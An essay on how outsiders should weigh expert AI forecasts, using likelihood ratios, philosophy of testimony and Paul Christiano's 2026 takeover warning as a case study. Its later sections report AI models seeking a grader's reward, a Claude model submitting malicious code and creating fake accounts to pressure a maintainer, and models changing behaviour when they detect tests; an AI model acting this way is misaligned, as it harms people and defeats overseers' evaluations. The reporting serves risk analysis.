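Levy describes two broad ways to decide whom to believe, assessing the argument or assessing its source, and notes that Goldman and his successors chose the second. They did so because an outsider could acquire an expert's training and evidence in only a few fields at most.

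In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi argues that anyone who has independent evidence for a claim can "cut the middleman" and use that evidence directly. He thinks an expert's opinion without such evidence is a weak reason to believe anything, because experts often do no better than novices and have the same biases. Experienced police drivers, for example, overrate their own driving about as much as novice ones do. He compares relying on expert opinion alone to trusting a watch that is right 55% of the time.

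A source that is right 55% of the time on yes-or-no questions, whichever answer is true, still provides some evidence. Its "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 55 divided by 45, or 1.2, which raises a 20% estimate to 23%. Ten such sources that all answered "yes" and were conditionally independent would raise the 20% estimate to 65%. Mizrahi's general finding also fits AI forecasting badly, since members of the public did far worse than experts in the 2022 tournament.

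### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake biting its tail. Other chemists could test the idea despite its unreliable source, and the ring structure proved correct. Similarly, an AI forecast isn't wrong just because an executive who owns company shares made it.

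A claim's source matters when the listener is relying on the speaker's word. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with closed eyes, who hears someone nearby describe the make and colour of each passing car. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until looking up and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded. The descriptions could still be correct, but the driver no longer has that reason to believe them, because a blindfolded person would say the same things whatever was on the road.

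An appeal to a forecaster's interests is fair if an outsider is relying on the forecaster's judgement and those interests make the forecaster likely to say the same thing even if it is false. The outsider can then conclude that the forecast is weaker evidence than it seemed, but not that it is wrong. The critic who compared AI 2027 to an OpenAI investor pitch mostly respects this limit, and accepts that people can be right for the wrong reasons.

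Beliefs can also have causes that nobody chose. The philosopher G. A. Cohen studied at Oxford, where most students accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition and statements that are true because of how the world is. At Harvard, where he might have gone instead, most students rejected it. Cohen was troubled to realise that he probably accepted the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, which has nothing to do with whether the distinction is sound. Many AI forecasters could similarly trace their views to a first job in Berkeley or a sceptical doctoral supervisor.

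Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that learning where a belief came from does much by itself to undermine it. He thinks it usually matters because it draws attention to a more familiar problem, such as disagreement among equally capable people. On this view, Cohen should worry about the clever people at Harvard who disagree with him, and he could have done so without thinking about his own past.

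Katia Vavova proposes in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief in question. She thinks learning what influenced a belief provides such a reason when the influence tends to produce errors. Being unable to prove one's own reliability is not a reason to revise, because if it were, people would have to give up nearly everything they believe.

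Vavova's principle works well for the stock analysts whose banks had underwritten the shares they recommended. Their recommendations did badly on average, so such an analyst had an independent reason to be less confident. The evidence about AI forecasters is thinner. Lifland knows that spending time with people who had shorter timelines helped to shift his median by three years, but the shift may have made his forecast more accurate. Their influence would give him a reason to revise it only if he had grounds to think that such company makes people's forecasts worse. The same applies to a sceptic who works among sceptics.

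### Arguments that anyone can check

If an outsider can inspect an argument completely, the speaker's identity should no longer matter. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, explains why using a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener sensibly believes the geologist. But if both then present full, equally good technical cases with references that check out, the geologist has at most a small advantage left.

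A speaker's credentials add little once someone fully understands the argument, but knowing the credentials doesn't remove the need to hear the argument. Suppose two people with the same credentials make surprising claims about physics, and one gives a detailed argument while the other relies on several unsupported assumptions. The first person's claim is still better supported, even though their credentials are equal.

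One piece of evidence can screen off another, meaning that once the first is known, the second adds nothing. Yudkowsky gives the example of a garden sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time while it is on. Someone who knows only that it is night should give a 9% chance that the pavement is slippery. Someone who knows that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, whether or not they know it is night, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler.

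Yudkowsky thinks truth, arguments and experts are connected in a similar chain. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts come to believe those claims because they see the arguments. So:

P(claim is true | argument and expert's belief) = P(claim is true | argument)

The principle that people who can follow an argument should judge it by its reasoning rather than its source suits Yudkowsky, who has no university degree and disagrees with many professors. By that same principle, the fact that it suits him is no objection for anyone who can follow the reasoning behind it.

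Yudkowsky admits that the equation is never exactly right in practice. A good authority is more likely to know about counterevidence, and a listener can't learn what someone missed from the evidence they did consider. Judging a step in an argument may also take intuition that comes from decades of experience. The economist Robin Hanson added in the comments that people rarely give a full technical case to an audience able to follow it, and that the arguments they present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but thought people still defer too much when they can partly evaluate an argument.

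People have already misjudged AI because counterarguments were missing. Ben Garfinkel later clarified that *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* mainly claims that nobody in the early or mid-2000s should have been very confident that AI would suddenly surpass humans, because the case for it had large gaps. Many of the arguments for gradual progress had not yet been published, so someone in 2005 could have studied every argument in print and still been overconfident. A number of people changed their minds when those arguments came out.

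An argument's persuasiveness depends both on whether its claim is true and on how much work went into defending it. These two factors are like the dice in an example from Yudkowsky. The results of two dice are unrelated until someone reveals their sum, but if the sum is 7 and one die shows 6, the other must show 1. Similarly, once a listener has found an argument persuasive, learning that a skilled team spent years on it should make its persuasiveness weaker evidence that the claim is true.

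A persuasive argument is weaker evidence for a claim when more skilled effort has gone into making it. Suppose that with ordinary effort, people can make a persuasive case for 60% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A true claim is then three times as likely as a false one to have a persuasive case. If years of skilled work raise these figures to 90% and 60%, it is only 1.5 times as likely. Sempere's worry about one-sided effort applies much less to readers who can check an argument's premises than to those who go by how convincing it feels.

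### Arguments that outsiders can only partly check

Most readers of AI forecasts can follow some steps of an argument and have to take others on trust. They should weigh both the argument and its source, and rely less on the source as they understand more of the argument. The figures in this example are invented, and every reader starts by giving the claim a 20% chance of being true.

| Reader | Ratio from the argument | Ratio the source still adds | New estimate |
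|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider who finds the argument plausible | 1.5 | 3 | 53% |
| Skilled reader who finds it sound | 10 | 1.2 | 75% |
| Skilled reader who finds a serious flaw | 0.1 | 1.2 | 3% |

The outsider's estimate of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying by 1.5 for the argument and by 3 for the source gives odds of 4.5 to 4, or 53%. The source has the larger effect because an expert's endorsement suggests that the steps the outsider couldn't check are sound. The skilled reader has checked those steps, so the same endorsement adds only a little. It may still add something because the expert might know of an objection that the reader has missed.

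Combining the skilled reader's 10 with the outsider's 3 would be a mistake. The result, 88%, would count the quality of the argument twice, once directly and once through the expert who noticed it.

The table also shows how useful a second opinion could be. If a skilled reader's estimate would be 75% after finding the argument sound and 3% after finding it unsound, an outsider at 53% should expect the reader to find it sound about seven times in ten. Either verdict would change the outsider's estimate a lot, probably much more than further information about the original expert's shareholdings would.

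People may also overrate their own skill at judging arguments. An outsider who treats a plausible argument as if it had a ratio of 10 and mostly ignores the source will reach 75% when 53% is justified. In a much later comment on Yudkowsky's post, a reader worried that popular cranks benefit from this, because their audiences believe they can follow the technical arguments and the cranks often explain themselves better than the experts.

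### Do outsiders know enough to judge experts?

Levy thinks outsiders face the same difficulty in judging the source as in judging the argument. Experts who judge a field other than their own are unreliable, a fault philosophers call epistemic trespassing. Levy argues that laypeople who settle a dispute between experts are at least as unreliable, even if they look only at the experts' interests and records.

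Track records can be hard to interpret. If new brake pads work, the mechanic evidently knows how to fit them, but this doesn't show that the car needed them. A customer could check by comparing the advice of several mechanics, but differences in their customers' driving styles might explain why the advice varies. Past predictions are often even harder to judge, because experts disagree about what counts as a success. Economists and epidemiologists, for example, can't agree on whether lockdowns saved lives overall, and a layperson is unlikely to be able to resolve the disagreement.

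According to Levy, people use Goldman's criteria only to extend trust they already have. For example, people who trust the major universities also trust their graduates, and distrust of the tobacco industry extends to the scientists it pays. Someone who starts with the wrong sources can check credentials and funding just as carefully and end up further from the truth. Levy thinks Fox News viewers choose experts the same way *New York Times* readers do, by accepting those picked by an outlet they trust.

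The objection is stronger against Anderson than against Goldman. She claims that ordinary citizens can find trustworthy experts with a web search, but Levy points out that persistent disputes have experts with excellent credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, who helped to cast doubt on climate science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Goldman claims only that evidence about a speaker can often strengthen or weaken a listener's reasons for belief. The driver in his example can recognise a blindfold without knowing anything about cars.

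Levy could answer that disputes this simple don't last. He says that if a criterion were enough to settle a dispute, people would already have used it. That is plausible for evolution or climate change, where the arguments are decades old, but AI forecasts are recent and new results arrive every month. Nobody could have used FrontierMath scores from September 2026 to judge forecasters in 2025. Readers can also accept some of the most useful facts in the AI debate without trusting either side, because the people embarrassed by those facts have admitted them, as with the bug in the AI 2027 model.

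Levy is more convincing about whether a forecaster's record is relevant. Judging how much a good forecast of benchmark scores supports the same forecaster's prediction about extinction requires some understanding of both subjects.

The objection should therefore lead outsiders to give the source less weight, but not to ignore it. Suppose the outsider in the table thinks there is an even chance that their reading of the signs of the source's reliability is worthless. If the reading is right, the outsider would see such signs and hear the endorsement in 60% of cases where the claim is true and 20% of cases where it is false. If the reading is worthless, both figures are 40%. Averaging the two possibilities gives 50% and 30%, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3. The outsider's estimate that the claim is true falls from 53% to 38%. Ignoring the source would lower it to 27%.

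Levy's own remedy is to improve the institutions that people already trust. When towns grew too large for buyers to know every seller, trade associations and food laws partly replaced personal reputation. Levy would like something similar for expert opinion, so that signs of trustworthiness match reliability more closely. This may well be better than training millions of people to read likelihood ratios, but it won't help someone who has to judge a warning about AI this year.

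### Counting one fact twice

An outsider who weighs both the argument and its source can easily count the same weakness against each. One critic of AI 2027 objects that the scenario treats AI agents as if they already worked much like employees, and suggests that its lead author absorbed such assumptions at OpenAI. If the assumption is weak, the outsider should find the argument less convincing, but shouldn't also trust the author less when the only evidence of bias is that the author made the assumption.

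In the earlier example, suppose that spotting the weak step lowers the argument's ratio from 3 to 1.5. With a source ratio of 3, the outsider's estimate is 53%. If the outsider also halves the source ratio because only a biased person would make such a mistake, this counts the same flaw twice and lowers the estimate to 36%.

Bias deserves a separate penalty if there is separate evidence for it, such as a shareholding. Even then, the penalty should apply only to the steps that an outsider takes on trust, because someone who has checked a calculation gains nothing by asking who paid for it. A flaw in the argument can also be evidence about the steps nobody has checked, since a careless author has probably been careless elsewhere. An outsider can test for this by asking whether the flaw would lower their opinion of the author's other work. If it would, a small extra penalty is fair, but it should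 be less than the one for the flaw itself.

### Paul Christiano's warning

On 9 November 2026, Paul Christiano began a series of public lectures in Toronto by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as someone trying to stop the US military. Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as fast as possible.

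Paul Christiano has given several other figures, which are easy to confuse. The earliest are in a footnote to *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), and the latest are in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a podcast interview.

| Date in 2026 | Forecast | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 9 September | 4% risk of losing control within one year, 15% within three | None |
| 9 November | About 50% risk of takeover within three years | Development goes as fast as possible |
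| 16 November | About 10% risk of takeover within one year | None |
| 16 November | Significantly more than 10% within one year | Developers take no precautions that slow them much |
| 16 November | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within one year | No slowdown |

Only the forecaster's one-year estimates are comparable between September and November. They rose from 4% to about 10%, so he treated the news of those ten weeks as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. September's 15% and November's roughly 50% aren't comparable, because only the first allows for a slowdown.

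The headlines were less precise. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) included the condition, but the subtitle of Wells's article reads "AI will probably kill most of us". In the first lecture, Christiano said that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. That can be true even if the probability of dying in an AI accident is well below 50%, as long as every other cause is less likely.

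His forecasts are consistent with each other. A 50% risk over three years, spread evenly, would be about 21% a year. He says much of the risk comes later, so a first-year figure between 10% and 21% fits. If a takeover within a year requires superintelligence, and superintelligence has a one-in-three chance of arriving in that time, he must think the chance of it leading to a takeover is more than 30%. An outsider can check this arithmetic without knowing anything about AI, but consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

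#### His ties and his record

Christiano has unusually many commitments, and they push in different directions.

| Tie | How it might affect what he says |
|---|---|
| Founder and head of the Alignment Research Center | The centre's work matters more if AI is dangerous |
| Member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee | The foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, which alarm could hurt, but danger also makes the committee more important |
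| Senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation | The centre tests AI models, so danger makes its work matter more too |
| Led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped to develop its best-known training method | He gets less credit if the method turns out to be inadequate |
| Long known for expecting gradual progress | A warning about sudden change is an awkward reversal |

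The OpenAI Foundation disclosed most of these when it appointed him and said that, in his government job, he would recuse himself from model evaluations and everything related to OpenAI. But readers may not learn about all his ties. The journalist Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, calls him "formerly of OpenAI" and doesn't mention that he had joined the foundation's board two months earlier. How well outsiders can account for his interests therefore depends on which article they read, as Levy would expect.

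His last two ties make the warning more informative. The training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards a model for answers that people rate highly, and Field reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton now describe it as a temporary fix. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) notes that he had long believed AI would take off relatively gradually and be made safe. His view has changed less than this suggests, since he already put the overall chance of an AI takeover at 22% in 2023 and has mostly changed his mind about how soon it could happen.

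He also wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until their security is better. He thinks this could take six to 12 months, and admits that few people share his view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). A pause would hold back the company he helps to oversee, so self-interest doesn't explain the proposal well. The proposal is good evidence that he means what he says, but as the earlier calculation showed, sincerity can make his forecast only somewhat more credible.

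He is one of the most respected researchers in AI alignment, but there is less evidence that he can forecast, which is a different skill. His best-known settled forecast, on the Mathematical Olympiad, underestimated AI, so it doesn't suggest that he habitually exaggerates.

The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (2026) describes a series that brings leading AI safety researchers to the public. Its organisers were unlikely to invite someone who thinks the danger is imaginary. An outsider therefore learns very little from the lecturer's alarm alone, and should pay more attention to what this particular lecturer used to think.

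#### His argument

Christiano set out his reasoning in the September statement, before the lectures:

1. AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI research. OpenAI has predicted that this might happen within 18 months. Christiano thinks it could take anywhere from several months to several years.
2. Automated researchers would improve AI, which would produce better automated researchers. Within six months there could be more progress in algorithms than in nearly a decade since the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believes the result would be superintelligence.
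3. Companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning to get as much reward as they can. This could lead agents to seek power and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that merely went along with reward during training.
4. Without more robust alignment, people would permanently lose control of superintelligent systems like this.

An outsider could accept most of this and still estimate a much lower risk. Someone who agrees with Christiano about what superintelligence would do, but gives it only a 3% chance of arriving within a year, gets a one-year risk of around 1%. So does someone who accepts his one-in-three chance of superintelligence but thinks it would take over only 3% of the time. The first person disagrees with him about timing, and they will know more about who was right by November 2027, but the second person's disagreement may last until superintelligence exists.

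The third step has the most direct evidence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a test of whether a model is trying to please its grader. The researchers trained models on invented documents to believe that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another, then observed whose wishes the models followed. Telling a model only that the grader likes a certain style of code would not be enough, because the model may adopt the style on the assumption that the user likes it too.

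Researchers ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more often, which supports Christiano's claim that reinforcement learning can teach models to pursue a high score. The result is also unflattering to OpenAI, which helped produce it and published it two months before Christiano joined the board. But pursuing a high score is very different from trying to seize power, and companies add safety training to the models they sell.

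Christiano's main example of such behaviour going wrong is a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. A Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the institute confirms this and reports that no harm resulted. When it replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

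Newer Claude models attacked less, which could be good news, but they also said more often that they were being tested. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's point that AI systems can notice a test and change their behaviour to suit the evaluator. If he is right, good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1, because unsafe models that recognise the test would behave well too.

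In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

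People who are worried about AI and people who aren't can both cite this review. It doesn't support the idea that AI was about to take over in July. But if limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, as Christiano fears. METR grew out of his research centre, so its doubts about alignment aren't fully independent of his. That connection also makes its finding that the current risk was low more persuasive, because anyone who expected METR to echo its founder's circle would have predicted a higher risk.

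| Part of the case | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| His forecasts are consistent | Yes, with a calculator |
| A Claude model attacked a real project | Mostly, because the institute and Anthropic both acknowledge it |
| Reinforcement learning made o3 more interested in its score | Partly, because the method is public but the versions of o3 are not |
| AI is speeding up research at Anthropic | Only through METR, which saw evidence that Anthropic redacted |
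| Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks | Only through METR, which based this on examples withheld from the public |
| Automated research would quickly lead to superintelligence | No, because it hasn't happened and experts disagree |
| Superintelligence would escape human control | No, for the same reasons |

An outsider can't check the rows that matter most to the size of the risk. Constantin reports that hundreds of new mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic helped change Christiano's mind, so Christiano's warning is partly based on evidence that an outsider may already have taken into account.

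#### What the warning could be worth

An outsider has to estimate the chance that the warning is sound separately from the chance of a takeover. The warning counts as sound here if a careful panel with full access to the companies' evidence would agree with Christiano's 50% estimate. This example assumes that the outsider's own reading of the argument is 1.5 times as likely if the warning is sound as if it isn't. It also assumes that someone with Christiano's ties and history would give the warning 50% of the time if it were sound and 20% of the time if it weren't, a ratio of 2.5. These figures are guesses, and the last column assumes a 1% chance of a takeover if the warning is unsound.

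| Initial chance that the warning is sound | After the argument and the source | Risk of takeover within three years, without a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48% | 25% |
| 2% | 7% | 4% |

The two outsiders heard the same lecture and trusted Christiano equally, yet one now sees about six times as much risk as the other because they started with different estimates. Knowing more about his ties wouldn't remove that difference. Even if he had no ties and his warning had a likelihood ratio of 5, the second outsider's estimate would reach only about 7%.

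### Are such numbers too unreliable for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in a 2024 essay that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of existential risk from AI, because no available method can justify the numbers.

Forecasters can sometimes get a probability from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents, but no past cases resemble the arrival of superintelligence closely enough. They can sometimes derive one from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroid impacts, but nobody has such a theory about AI. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor regard as a guess that looks more precise than it is.

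They also doubt that anyone can show skill at such guesses. Suppose one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 0.01%. If it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001, so both look almost perfect. It would take hundreds of similar events to tell them apart, but human extinction can happen only once. Good scores on ordinary questions don't solve this, because skill at judging 30% chances doesn't guarantee skill at judging tiny ones.

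Their last objection is political. A democratic state needs to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and they don't think a risk estimate that reasonable people can reject is enough. They recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible.

Christiano concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says that his percentages state a subjective belief and show roughly how large he thinks the problem is, and that he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Defenders of such numbers can add that "high risk" is also a guess, and a less useful one because listeners can't tell whether it means 5% or 50%. Without the figures, nobody could have noticed that his one-year estimate had more than doubled since September.

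A government that rejects numerical estimates of AI risk still has to judge that risk, just as a person choosing a career has to make some assumption about AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of AI with electricity also relies on past cases, and someone who expects superintelligence can object that electricity, unlike the AI they expect, could not do research.

The estimates are unreliable. The two sides in the adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%, which can't both be close to the truth. A government that bans something because of the higher number, or does nothing because of the lower one, is taking a side in a dispute that experts haven't settled.

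The case for some policies depends little on the risk estimate. Christiano says intruders he calls "extremely unsophisticated" recently got into systems at both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their work on algorithms. Better security would protect these companies from thieves and foreign governments even if AI never tried to take over anything, so it passes Narayanan and Kapoor's test. Pausing all work on algorithms for up to a year is harder to justify that way, because it would delay useful products and cost a great deal, and the case for it is much stronger at a 10% risk than at 0.01%. An outsider could support better security without deciding whether to believe Christiano's forecast, but would have to judge the forecast to support the pause.
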